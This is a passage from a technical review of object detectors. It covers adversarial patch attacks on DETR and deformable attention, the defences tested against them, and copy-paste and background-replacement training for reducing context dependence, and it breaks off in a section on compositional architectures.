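- At 10, it gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999) = 22,026/23,025 = 96%.

In the last case, only 4% of the weight is left for the rest of the image. An ordinary convolutional layer uses the same learned weights for every image, so a patch can't increase its own share in this way.

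*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one token can dominate the information that nearly all the others receive. The network derives a "query" and a "key" from each token, and a logit measures how well one token's query matches another's key. In trained transformers, the queries tend to lie close together, and the keys form a separate cluster. If a patch moves its key towards the queries, that key can become the best match for almost all of them.

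Ordinary patch searches mostly miss this weakness because attention weights often change very little in response to small changes in the image. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore searched for patches that raised the logits directly. They tested four versions of DETR, which differ in backbone size and feature map resolution, on 100 COCO images. The table gives mAP with a 64-by-64-pixel patch.

| DETR version | No patch | Patch optimised only on the output | Patch that also targets attention |
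|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| ResNet50, finer map | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| ResNet101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 |
| ResNet101, finer map | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

According to the paper's summary, patches covering 0.5% of the input cut DETR's mAP to less than 3%. That result, an mAP of 2.1, came from a patch covering up to 0.64%. With the next smaller size, just under 0.49%, the lowest mAP was 3.3. The discrepancy is small, but the 2.1 also comes from the most vulnerable of the four versions. The least vulnerable version kept an mAP of 21.0.

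These scores are good evidence that the patch affected distant objects, because it was near the top left corner and Lovisotto and colleagues ignored any box that lay mostly inside it. For the most vulnerable version, they also made a patch designed only to capture attention in the first encoder layer, without considering the detector's output. It did just as much damage, so the patch must have worked through attention.

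The patches that worked against DETR were a tenth of the size of those used against YOLOv3, but they had an easier task. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised a patch for each image in a fixed place, while the YOLOv3 patches had to work on any image, and some of them in any position. Both detectors would have to go through the same test to show whether DETR is much more vulnerable.

### Does deformable attention solve the problem?

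Deformable DETR blocks this attack because each query reads only a few points, for example four. The network calculates their positions from the query's own features, so no single key is available to every query. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that the earlier attack on attention did little to Deformable DETR, even with larger patches.

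They then developed an attack that changes which parts of the image the queries attend to. In one version, a patch redirects the queries to a second patch, whose pattern disrupts detection. AP fell to 0% with patches covering less than 0.4% of the image. The evaluation used only 40 images, but a fall to zero is too large to be due to chance. Deformable attention therefore removes one weakness but leaves another.

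Distance still seems to matter. The attack worked better with more patches and when they were spread evenly over the image. Alam and colleagues suggest that more patches help because they shorten the average distance from each pixel to the nearest patch.

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, August 2026) showed how strongly such detectors depend on the attention weights in their encoders. They optimised a faint change to the whole image to scramble the encoder's attention at the positions of detected objects, without using the detector's output as a target. Because they changed the whole image instead of adding a patch, their results can't show whether a change in one place affects objects far away.

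On 5,000 COCO images, DETR's mAP fell from 42.1 to 0.97. The mAP of DINO, a newer detector with deformable attention that is unrelated to DINOv2, fell from 56.8 to 1.44. Random noise of the same strength reduced their mAP only to 39.9 and 56.2, respectively. Even a larger version of DINO, with more than a billion parameters, fell from 62.1 to 11.6.

Jayasundara and colleagues scrambled attention in four ways, and each brought DETR below 3 mAP. They conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself, but a change to the image passes through the backbone first, so it also alters the features that attention mixes. An attack that disrupted those features as much but left the attention weights unchanged would be a useful comparison. An earlier attack of the same strength, aimed at the detector's output, had reduced the two detectors to 4.1 and 7.3 mAP.

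### Training a detector to recognize patches

A defence that works against existing patches may fail against an attacker who knows about it, because the attacker can search for patches that fool both the detector and the defence. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, added "patch" as an extra category to YOLOv2. They trained the new detector, Ad-YOLO, partly on photographs of people with 160 known patches pasted onto them, so that it would report both the person and the patch. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, from 73.05 to 72.35 mAP on PASCAL VOC. Under attack, Ad-YOLO's AP for people was 80.3, compared with 33.9 for the unprotected detector.

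Ji and colleagues optimised new patches against Ad-YOLO, which is a harder test than reusing old ones. But they used the same search method that had produced the training patches and did not adapt it to the defence.

Later results are less favourable. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Against two types of patch missing from its training data, Ad-YOLO's AP for people was only 18.3 and 8.2. Retraining it on a larger, more varied collection that still excluded both types raised the scores to 22.4 and 37.5.

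Ad-YOLO probably wouldn't help much with an ordinary extra object. An elephant doesn't look like the patches Ad-YOLO was trained on, and labeling the elephant a "patch" would not help the detector find the missing cup. The training approach, in which the detector learns to find people despite a disruptive pattern, might carry over, but the training images would need to include pasted objects.

### Removing suspicious regions

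Other defences look for a patch in the image, erase or smooth it, and then run the detector as usual. They differ in how they recognize a patch. Zheng and colleagues tested nine practical defences, including Ad-YOLO, with 11 detectors and patches pasted onto people. The table gives AP for people at an IoU of 0.5, which averaged 30.7 without a defence.

| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP | Lowest AP | If the attacker knows the defence |
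|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Regions unlike normal images | 76.5 | 55.8 | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | Regions that differ in meaning from their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Learned appearance of patches | 75.9 | 46.9 | Weakened |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 | Easier to bypass, with smoother patches |
| Ad-YOLO | Learned appearance of patches | 63.1 | 26.6 | Weakened |
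| SAC | Learned outline of patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Unusually complex image regions | 58.9 | 19.0 | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | Unusually strong features | 56.7 | 6.4 | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | Regions unlike normal images | 56.2 | 12.0 | Relatively robust |

The defences that best withstand attackers who know about them are mostly not the ones that do best against known patches. Jedi and Zmask are hard to bypass because they detect properties that make a patch effective, and suppressing those properties weakens the patch. But their average scores are among the lowest, so losing little under an adaptive attack doesn't make them good defences. Saha and colleagues also broke a patch detector and a blurring filter with attacks that took these defences into account.

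PAD has a high average and resists adaptive attacks well, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a self-driving car. In tests with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them, and many of the other defences did better.

A defense can locate a patch accurately and still fail to restore the detection. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, prevented more attacks. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure the accuracy of the final detections.

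These results are for patches on the object itself. A remote patch might be easier to defend against, because erasing it doesn't erase part of the person. But the defences were worse at finding small patches, and the patches that worked against DETR covered less than 1% of the image. Zheng and colleagues did not test which effect is stronger.

Their tests with natural-looking patches, which resemble things such as a dog or a cartoon, give some idea of how the filters would treat an ordinary object. These patches were weaker, leaving AP for people at 71 to 73 without any defence, compared with 34 to 44 for three types that were more conspicuous. They were also harder to counter. NutNet raised AP by only 7 to 10 points against them and SAC by almost nothing, whereas NutNet raised it by 31 to 38 points against the other types.

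An elephant from a photograph should be even harder for these filters to find, because it really is part of a normal image. If a filter did remove it, the detector might find the cup again, but it would miss the elephant. It is acceptable for a detector to miss an adversarial patch, but not a pedestrian or an animal on the road.

### Masking half the image at a time

A defence doesn't have to recognize a patch if it can look at the scene without it. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, used this idea to build a system with a mathematical guarantee. It works as follows:

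1. Lay evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, blank out everything on one side and run an ordinary detector on the rest. Then do the same with the other side blanked out.
3. Run the detector on the full image as well.
4. Combine the boxes from all these runs and remove duplicates.

If a line divides the image without crossing the patch, blanking out the patch's side removes the whole patch. A distant patch is easiest to handle, because a line between the patch and a cup leaves the whole cup visible. If the patch is on the cup, the system must recognize the cup from the part on the other side of the line.

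The guarantee applies to individual objects in labelled test images. For each object, a program checks every allowed patch position for a masked image that excludes the patch and still yields a good enough box. If it finds one for every position, no pattern within such a patch can stop the system from reporting a correctly labelled box over part of that object, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

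Removing duplicates complicates the proof. ObjectSeeker drops a box from a masked image if a same-label box from the full image covers more than a set share of it. An attacker may control the boxes from the full image, so the proof has to allow for the worst possible box.

Suppose a cup fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the set share is 60%, and a masked image without the patch gives a box over the left 80% of the cup. The attacker can only get this box removed by producing another "cup" box that covers more than 60% of it, and therefore more than 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the cup. So the output contains a "cup" box over more than 48% of the cup, whether or not the original box survives.

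This guarantee ensures only that the object does not disappear from the output entirely. The guaranteed box can be much too large, because the proof is based only on how much of the object the box covers. An attacker can also still cause false detections.

ObjectSeeker can run without knowing the size of the patch, but proving that it will detect an object requires assuming a limit on the patch, such as one square covering 1% of the pixels. An earlier system, DetectorGuard, could guarantee detection for only about 30% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 10% of those in COCO, even when a patch of this size was far from the object. ObjectSeeker increased the guaranteed share by about 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the test. Even a 40-point gain would leave about half of COCO's objects without a guarantee.

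On images without a patch, accuracy fell by only about 1%. The main drawback is computing time. With k lines in each direction, the detector runs 4k + 1 times, which is 121 times for 30 lines. The first YOLO processes 45 images per second, so one photograph would take 2.7 seconds unless the runs happened in parallel. According to Zheng and colleagues, the computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches.

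ObjectSeeker also did worse than the best filters against a known attack. In a test on YOLOv3 with one patch per image, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP for people of 32.2 without a defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. However, the filters offer no guarantee against a new attack.

Of these defences, masking has the best chance of helping with an ordinary extra object, such as an elephant, because it assumes nothing about what the disruptive region looks like. The published guarantees wouldn't cover a large elephant, since one of 200 by 200 pixels takes up 13% of a 640-by-480 image. But if the elephant makes the detector miss a cup, masking the elephant's side of a line between them could still let the detector find the cup. The elephant would also stay in the output, provided the detector finds it in the full image or a masked one. These predictions follow from the system's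 design, but Xiang and colleagues developed and tested it for patches.

### Checking the output

A defence can also leave the image unchanged and check whether the detector's output makes sense. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which compares the detector's boxes with separate estimates of where objects of any kind are. If an estimate indicates an object where there is no matching box, the system issues an alert. This reduces accuracy on normal images by less than 1%. For the objects it covers, the guarantee holds even against attackers who know the defence.

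The same check might detect that an added elephant has made the detector miss a cup, if the separate estimate still shows an object there. But it would only raise an alarm, and a person or another system would have to find out what was missing.

A different kind of check looks for objects that don't fit the scene, like a pizza in a Zen garden. It could use a measure such as NPMI, which Zlotnikov and colleagues calculated for pairs of objects and scenes. This could catch a patch that makes a detector report an out-of-place object. A patch that only makes objects disappear leaves no odd label to flag, although an empty list of detections for a busy street would be suspicious.

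None of the 11 defences that Zheng and colleagues compared checks how well objects fit the scene, so their tests with attackers who know about the defence don't show how well such a check would resist them. An attacker who knew about the check could aim for a plausible error, such as making the detector call a bus a truck. The check wouldn't help much in the living room either, because it would flag the elephant, which is really there, and miss the detector's failure to find the cup.

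## Does training on altered scenes make detectors less dependent on context?

Training on altered scenes makes detectors somewhat less dependent on context, but the evidence is limited. Most researchers have measured only accuracy on ordinary photographs, which usually improves a little. The few who tested dependence on context found small improvements on photographs and larger ones on artificial test scenes.

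Training on altered scenes is meant to break the link between an object and its usual surroundings. COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with extra labels, has 2,209 images of skis with a person but only 29 of skis without one. A network trained on these images can use the person as a clue to the skis. Pasting skis into another 2,180 images without people would make skis appear equally often with and without a person. If about half of all the training images contain people, the presence of a person would then no longer make skis more likely.

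### How copy-paste training works

Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, used a particularly simple procedure:

1. Pick two training images at random, resize each by a random factor and randomly flip them.
2. Choose some of the objects in the first image at random and cut them out along their masks.
3. Paste them into the second image at random. The new image is I₁ × α + I₂ × (1 − α), where α is 1 on the pasted objects and 0 everywhere else.
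4. Correct the labels. Delete the label of any object that is now completely hidden, and redraw the boxes and masks of those that are partly hidden.

The last step affects how much the detector learns to rely on context. If a pasted giraffe covers a cup and the cup keeps its label, training rewards the detector for reporting a hidden cup. The detector could only infer the cup from its surroundings.

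Many versions also blend the pasted object into the scene, because a detector might learn to find cut edges instead of objects. Ghiasi and colleagues found that blurring the edge of the object's mask, α, made no real difference. An earlier method also pasted "distractors", unlabelled objects from other categories, so that cut edges would appear around things the detector should ignore.

Copy-paste training can produce pictures of a giraffe beside a football player, at wildly different scales. These pictures resemble those in the transplant experiment, but here the detector learns from them with correct labels. If the giraffe makes the detector miss the player, that counts as an error during training. Copy-paste training could therefore reduce non-local effects as well as help with out-of-place objects. Saha and colleagues used the same idea against adversarial patches.

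### Does a pasted object have to fit the scene?

Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, argued that training on altered scenes does make detectors less dependent on context. They trained a network to predict which object category belongs in a blanked-out box, using only the pixels around the box. For each training image, they tried 200 random boxes, kept those where the network scored some category above 0.8, and pasted objects of that category into them.

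One experiment used only 1,464 training images, from PASCAL VOC, and a separate detector for each of the 20 categories. Average AP was 58.0 without pasting objects into the images, 56.9 with random pasting and 62.0 with pasting guided by context. Random pasting lowered AP for boats from 47.8 to 41.9 but raised it for birds from 48.8 to 55.1, perhaps because birds appear in many kinds of scene. When one detector learned all 20 categories together, guided pasting raised average AP by only 1.3 points.

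Two years later, Ghiasi and colleagues reported gains from random pasting. They trained seven versions of Mask R-CNN on COCO's 118,000 images, and box AP rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points in each. With a tenth of the images, the gain was 4.8 to 6.9 points, depending on how strongly they also resized the images.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because random pasting helped Ghiasi and colleagues most when they had the least data. Even then, though, they had a tenth of COCO, which is eight times as many images as Dvornik and colleagues had. The length of training doesn't explain the difference either. Ghiasi and colleagues trained some models for hundreds of passes through the data, but random pasting also helped with the usual 24 or 36.

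The mix of natural and pasted examples may matter more. Dvornik and colleagues had 87 images with birds and pasted birds into about half of the other 1,377, or roughly eight pasted pictures for every natural one. For a category tied to one kind of scene, such as boats, so many misplaced examples could teach the detector to ignore the scene, even though it helps in the test photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues paste only some of one image's objects into a second image, which keeps its own objects, so most objects stay in their original surroundings.

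The two findings are also compatible. Ghiasi and colleagues showed that random pasting can be better than none, but they did not test whether guided pasting is better still. In *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection*, Petersen, Abati and colleagues (2025) compared random and guided placement directly on 67,279 street images. They used an image generator to paint in new objects in place of existing ones, at random locations, or at realistic positions and sizes on the road, pavement or open ground. The table gives the mAP of a Faster R-CNN at two image sizes.

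| Where the new objects go | 800 × 456 pixels | 1,600 × 900 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No new objects | 37.8 | 50.4 |
| In place of existing objects | 38.5 | 50.7 |
| Random locations | 38.2 | 51.3 |
| Realistic locations | 39.2 | 52.0 |

Realistic locations gave the best results at both sizes, while random locations beat existing ones only at the larger size. Rare categories gained the most. The score for trailers rose from 21.7 to 25.3 at the larger size, while the score for pedestrians hardly changed. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of the field, also attributes significant gains to realistic placement when training data are scarce.

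However, all these scores come from ordinary photographs. Placing cars on roads gives the detector more cars to learn from, but it also preserves the link between cars and roads. The placement that most improves accuracy on ordinary photographs may therefore do little to make a detector less dependent on context.

### Replacing the background

Designers can also keep the objects in training images and change everything around them, with mixed results. Petersen and colleagues found that an existing method of this kind only lowered accuracy. *Data Augmentation via Latent Diffusion Models for Detecting Smell-Related Objects* (2025), a study of historical paintings, found that repainting only the background also made a YOLOv11 detector worse.

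By contrast, *Bg-Mix* (2026) reports gains of 2.6 and 3.3 mAP for two detectors on one set of electron microscope images, and 0.8 for both on another. Keeping the objects in their original positions worked best, and hard edges did slightly better than blurred ones. Backgrounds in microscope images differ far less than a kitchen and a beach do, so these results are weak evidence about everyday scenes.

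Generated images can also have faulty labels. *Gen-n-Val* (2025) points out that a generator asked for one object may draw several, and that the masks may be poor. If a generated background contains an unlabelled cat, training on that image teaches the detector to ignore cats. Faulty labels could explain some of the losses, although the two studies that found the losses did not test this.

### Accuracy and dependence are different things

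A detector can become less dependent on context without getting better. Suppose it finds 60% of objects in typical scenes and 50% in unusual ones. If training lowers the first figure to 52% and leaves the second at 50%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, but the detector is no better in unusual scenes. A useful test therefore reports both figures.

In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) did this for image classifiers that label several objects per picture. They chose the 20 COCO-Stuff categories that depended most on a companion category, as skis do on a person, and measured mAP on images with and without the companion.

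| Training method | Companion absent | Companion present |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Remove images that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Give images without the companion 10 times the weight | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Penalise overlapping evidence | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| Split the features | 28.8 | 66.0 |

Removing the images that show both the object and its companion almost closed the gap between performance with and without the companion, but mostly by greatly reducing performance when the companion was present. Extra weight helped performance the most when the companion was absent, but lowered it by 5.4 points when the companion was present.

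The last two methods are the paper's own. The first maps the image regions that the classifier relies on for each category, and penalises overlap between the maps for skis and for the person. A further term keeps the maps close to their original positions, because training could otherwise reduce the overlap by moving them away from both objects.

The second method divides the network's final features into two halves. When skis appear without a person, training updates only the weights for the first half and replaces the second half with its recent average. When both appear, training uses all the features. This forces the first half to learn what skis look like on their own, while the second can still learn from the person. Because images of skis without people are rare, each also counts √(2,209/29) = 8.7 times as much in training.

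Singh and colleagues then tested the classifiers on UnRel, a set of photographs of unusual combinations. Splitting the features raised mAP from 42.0 to 52.1, but only three of the 20 categories appear in UnRel. The method may also be less reliable for attributes such as "long legs". In one comparison on animal pictures, the original paper reported that the score for this attribute rose from 18.5 to 29.1, while the reproduction study *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) found that it fell from 12.0 to 9.4.

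Singh and colleagues left detection to future work. Detectors have less need for the overlap penalty because their training labels already include boxes showing where each object is. Feature splitting could probably work in the part of a two-stage detector that assigns categories, but it would not help when an object never gets a suitable box. Zlotnikov and colleagues believe the lack of suitable boxes is the main problem in unsuitable scenes.

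### Pasting in objects that don't belong

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured dependence in current detectors and tried to reduce it through pasting. They used NPMI to sort pairs of object categories from typical, such as a toaster and a microwave, to atypical, such as a toaster and a car. They then compared how well models recognized an object in COCO photographs when its partner was typical and when it was atypical. The gap was 5 to 11 percentage points across five families of models. It was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more pre-training data did not reduce it.

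Their remedy changes which objects to paste into a training image by favouring categories that rarely or never appear with the category of the image's largest labelled object. If that object is a toaster, the method is more likely to paste a giraffe than a microwave.

Compared with standard training, this narrowed the gap by at most 1.6 points on COCO photographs and by up to 23.0 points on the researchers' own benchmark of 5,523 generated scenes. Gairola and colleagues report no loss in overall performance. The 23.0-point result comes from scenes that include pairs of categories never seen together in COCO's training images, the kind of pairs the method adds. The COCO result is probably a better guide to what users would notice in ordinary photographs.

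Gairola and colleagues also compared existing training methods. Ordinary pasting narrowed the gap on the generated scenes, while most methods without pasting left it unchanged or narrowed it by lowering both scores. Their claim that ordinary pasting reproduces the natural combinations of objects seems too strong, because a randomly chosen object doesn't depend on what is already in the picture and so should at least dilute those combinations. However, objects pasted together from one photograph do remain in their original combination.

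This test is fairly close to the elephant problem because it measures how an object's neighbours affect its recognition. But the typical and atypical photographs show different objects, so the test can't measure how adding an elephant affects recognition of a particular cup.

### Making the features agree

In *Consistency Beyond Contrast*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined new backgrounds with an additional training loss. They placed the same objects in front of several generated landscapes, skies and seasonal scenes, and trained two open-vocabulary detectors on these groups of images. They also pasted objects from other categories into empty parts of some images.

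The loss compares each category's features across the backgrounds. For example, it rises when snow moves a dog's features away from the average for dogs on all the backgrounds, or closer to those of other categories. This targets feature interference more directly than training on pasted images alone, which penalises only errors in the output.

On two benchmarks where detectors search for objects from written descriptions, AP rose by 14.9 and 16.3 points. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds in one benchmark, the ordinary detectors lost accuracy, while those trained on cut-out objects against new backgrounds did about as well as on the original pictures. This is good evidence that the retrained detectors depend less on the background, but they may also have become used to composite pictures. Testing them on photographs of the same objects in different real places would separate the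 two effects.

### Retraining YOLO26 on altered scenes

Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26 on COCO's training images plus about 11,000 altered ones, which made the training set 9% larger. They trained a separate version for each of five alterations: replacing the background with a natural one, or shrinking, enlarging, rotating or moving the object. Three more versions used artificial backgrounds. The baseline had the same 40 passes of training without the extra images.

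The table gives their results on 990 ordinary photographs kept out of training. The last column shows performance on swapped natural backgrounds as a percentage of performance on unaltered photographs.

| Extra training images | Reported AP | Missed objects | Number of predictions | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | – | – | 34.6 |
| Swapped background | 89.9 | −17.7% | +36.1% | 38.5 |
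| Object shrunk | 90.3 | −21.1% | +22.3% | 35.6 |
| Object enlarged | 88.8 | −8.9% | +26.1% | 35.6 |
| Object rotated | 89.9 | −17.7% | +29.2% | 34.8 |
| Object moved | 90.0 | −18.7% | +23.3% | 35.2 |
| Solid colour | 89.5 | −14.6% | +21.9% | 35.5 |
| Smooth gradient | 90.0 | −18.7% | +23.1% | 35.8 |
| Blurry noise | 90.4 | −22.0% | +23.0% | 35.5 |

Training with the five main alterations raised AP on ordinary photographs by 1.1 to 2.6 points and reduced misses by 8.9% to 21.1%. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that such training can partly prevent prediction suppression, but the results on altered scenes only weakly support this. Even the detector trained on swapped backgrounds improved only from 34.6% to 38.5% on new ones. Training on rotated objects raised the same measure much more on rotated objects, from 59.4% to 82.3%, but this mainly shows that the detector learned what rotated objects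 look like.

The preprint also reports that training on swapped backgrounds raised the average score on the other four alterations by 11.3 points. That figure compares the new detector's average on those four with the baseline's average on all five, including its very low score on swapped backgrounds. On the same four alterations, the baseline averages 87.2% and the new detector 88.0%, a gain of only 0.8 points.

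The figures for ordinary photographs have problems too. In every row, the reported AP and the number of missed objects per 100 images add up to exactly 100. That would be a strange coincidence for a real AP, which also depends on false alarms. The total would always be 100 if the researchers counted one object per image and reported the percentage found as AP. That score wouldn't fall when the detector made more false alarms.

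Part of the gain could therefore come from making more predictions. If the baseline found 87.7 objects per 100 images, it made at least 87.7 predictions. Training on swapped backgrounds raised the number of predictions by 36.1%, which would be at least 31.7 more per 100 images, but the detector found only 2.2 more of the counted objects. The other added predictions could be other real objects, duplicates or false alarms. Zlotnikov and colleagues don't report the number of false alarms for this experiment.

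The source of the altered images is also unclear. According to the appendix, they came from COCO's training set, but according to the preprint's checklist, they came from 3,961 validation images, separate from the 990 test images. If the checklist is right, the retrained detectors were trained on objects that were not in the baseline's training data, and these new objects could have improved accuracy even without the alterations.

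Two controls would settle much of this question. The first is to train another version with 11,000 unaltered copies of the same source images, which would show whether the alterations matter. The second is to lower the baseline's confidence threshold until it makes as many predictions as a retrained detector, then compare their misses and false alarms. This would show whether the retrained detector is better at finding objects or only makes more predictions.

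## Does a different architecture keep objects apart?

Some architectures keep objects apart better than ordinary detectors, but the best evidence comes from vehicles partly hidden behind other things. Nobody seems to have tried any of these architectures on the basic elephant test, which adds an object to a scene without covering the others.

An architectural remedy removes or changes the connections that let an added elephant affect the detection of a cup, whereas training on altered scenes leaves those connections in place.

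### Running the network on each region separately

The most direct remedy is to crop each region and process it separately, as the original R-CNN did. An elephant outside the cup's crop then can't change the cup's features or score. Saha and colleagues' narrowed YOLOv2 applies the same idea less strictly, since it still processes the whole image in one pass.

An added object could still affect R-CNN's detection of other objects indirectly, in two ways. It could change which crops the network received, because R-CNN searched the whole image for candidate regions. It could also affect the results through non-maximum suppression (NMS), which compares boxes from different crops.

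Cropping also doesn't remove unwanted pixels inside the box. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' test, those pixels were enough to keep the "zebra" label on the cat. A network trained on crops might have done better.

The main drawback of processing each proposal separately is time. Faster R-CNN passes 300 proposals to its second stage, so the network would have to run 300 times instead of once. R-CNN was also less accurate than Fast R-CNN, but Fast R-CNN changed the training as well, so the difference doesn't measure the value of context. Borji's classifiers lost only about a point without the surroundings, but a detector must also reject crops that show half a car or a shadow, and the surroundings may matter more for that.

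### Objects as parts that vote

CompositionalNets share one pass over the image among all objects but change how the detector uses the resulting features. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the design in most detail. It treats an object as a set of parts in a typical arrangement:

1. A CNN called VGG-16 turns the image into a feature map. VGG-16 dates from 2014. The detector scales the list of features at each position, f, to length 1.
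2. The detector compares f with a dictionary of common patterns, which it learned by grouping similar features from the training images. Many patterns correspond to parts, such as the top of a bicycle wheel. The likelihood of f under a pattern μ is proportional to e^(30 μ·f), where μ·f is 1 for a perfect match. A match of 0.9 therefore counts e³ = 20 times less than a perfect one.
3. For each category, a template stores how often each pattern occurs at each place, such as wheels at the bottom of a car. The likelihood of f at that place is the average over all patterns, weighted by these frequencies. Each category has four templates for different viewpoints, and the detector uses the one that fits best.
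4. An "occluder model" provides a second explanation for the features at each place. It learned from photographs without any of the target objects, and it has no fixed layout. The detector keeps whichever explanation fits better, then adds up the logarithms of these likelihoods over the whole template.

The fourth step limits how much a hidden part can lower an object's score. Suppose a person stands in front of a car's wheel, and the features there have a likelihood of 0.0001 under the car template and 0.1 under the occluder model. The occluder model changes that location's contribution to the car's score from ln 0.0001 = −9.2 to ln 0.1 = −2.3, and the visible door and windows still count in full.

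*Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a detector by sliding the templates over the feature map. At each position, every part that fits adds to the score for an object centred there, which the researchers call voting. Other templates vote for two opposite corners of the box. So a car's visible door and rear wheel can indicate where its front bumper must be, even if a bush covers it. The detector doesn't need a region proposal network.

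### Splitting the context from the object

A template learned from whole bounding boxes also includes the surroundings. Aeroplanes often appear against blue sky, so blue sky becomes part of the aeroplane template. If a bush hides most of an aeroplane, an empty patch of sky may score as high as the aeroplane.

Wang and colleagues therefore use two models at each position, one for the context and one for the object:

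p(f) = w × p(f | context) + (1 − w) × p(f | object)

To train the two models, the detector first groups features from outside the labelled boxes into typical kinds of surroundings. Any feature inside a box that is similar enough to one of these groups also counts as context. This separates an aeroplane from the sky between its wing and tail, even though the training labels contain only boxes. The designer chooses the weight w. At 0.5, the two models count equally, which gives the earlier CompositionalNet that does not separate objects from context.

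The table works through two positions in a possible aeroplane, with invented likelihoods.

| Position | Context model | Object model | Combined, w = 0.5 | Combined, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Wing | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

For the sky at w = 0.2, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. With equal weights, the sky is as good evidence for an aeroplane as the wing, but at w = 0.2 the wing counts almost three times as much.

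The occluder model can strengthen this effect. If its likelihood for the sky is 0.3, the aeroplane template fits the sky better at w = 0.5, but the occluder model fits it better at w = 0.2. The occluder model gives the same value for every category, so the sky is then no longer evidence for "aeroplane" over "bus".

### Where the gains come from

Wang and colleagues trained their detector on unobstructed vehicles from PASCAL3D+, a set of photographs with labelled viewpoints. For one test, they pasted people, animals and plants from COCO over other vehicles and the background around them. For another, they used COCO photographs in which the vehicles were already partly hidden.

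Their AP score is simpler than the usual one. It is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring box has the right category and an IoU above 0.5. The "most hidden" columns below are for vehicles with 60 to 80% of their area covered. In the pasted images, 40 to 60% of the surroundings were covered too.

| Detector | Pasted test, uncovered | Pasted test, most hidden | COCO, uncovered | COCO, most hidden |
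|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98.0 | 27.0 | 77.2 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained with blanked-out patches | 97.4 | 37.5 | 80.7 | 33.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained with pasted objects | – | – | 82.5 | 45.6 |
| CompositionalNet on Faster R-CNN's proposals, w = 0 | 73.1 | 46.5 | 60.0 | 38.6 |
| CompositionalNet with voting, w = 0.5 | 91.7 | 59.8 | 81.6 | 40.4 |
| CompositionalNet with voting, w = 0.2 | 92.6 | 68.2 | 86.8 | 59.6 |
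| CompositionalNet with voting, w = 0 | 94.0 | 66.8 | 89.4 | 54.4 |

The paper reports that the version with w = 0.2 beats the ordinary Faster R-CNN by 41 points in the pasted images and 35 points in the COCO photographs when vehicles are most hidden. Part voting and the context split both contribute to these gains. In the pasted images, the detector without the split (w = 0.5) gains 32.8 points, and the split adds 8.4. In the COCO photographs, the detector without the split gains 15.8 points, and the split adds 19.2.

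The context split may matter more on COCO because the training images came from PASCAL3D+. A template that has learned the typical surroundings in PASCAL3D+ may fit those in COCO poorly. The pasted test used vehicles from PASCAL3D+, so the visible background resembled the training backgrounds.

Voting for the box is essential. When Wang and colleagues used the CompositionalNet only to classify Faster R-CNN's proposals, it did much worse, even on uncovered vehicles. The templates require the object's centre to be in the middle of the box, but proposals tend to enclose only its visible part.

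CompositionalNet scored best on uncovered vehicles when it used no context (w = 0), while a little context helped when much of the vehicle was hidden. This makes sense because surroundings are most useful when the object itself provides little evidence.

The COCO scores for the most hidden vehicles appear to come from only 57 images, since all seven scores in that column are multiples of 1/57. If so, Faster R-CNN found 14 of the vehicles and the CompositionalNet with w = 0.2 found 34. That difference is too large to be chance, but w = 0.2 beat w = 0 by only three images.

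Part of the gain doesn't require a new architecture. Training Faster R-CNN with pasted objects raised its score on these images from 24.6 to 45.6, which accounts for 21 of the 35 points. The remaining 14 points amount to eight images, but the CompositionalNet also led by 12 to 15 points on vehicles that were less hidden, where there were more images.

Kortylewski and colleagues compared a CompositionalNet with ResNeXt, the ordinary network that supplied its features, on a simpler task, naming vehicles in cropped COCO photographs. Pasting objects into the training images nearly closed the gap between the two, raising ResNeXt's average accuracy from 88.5% to 94.1% and the CompositionalNet's from 94.8% to 95.0%.

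### Pasted objects around the vehicle

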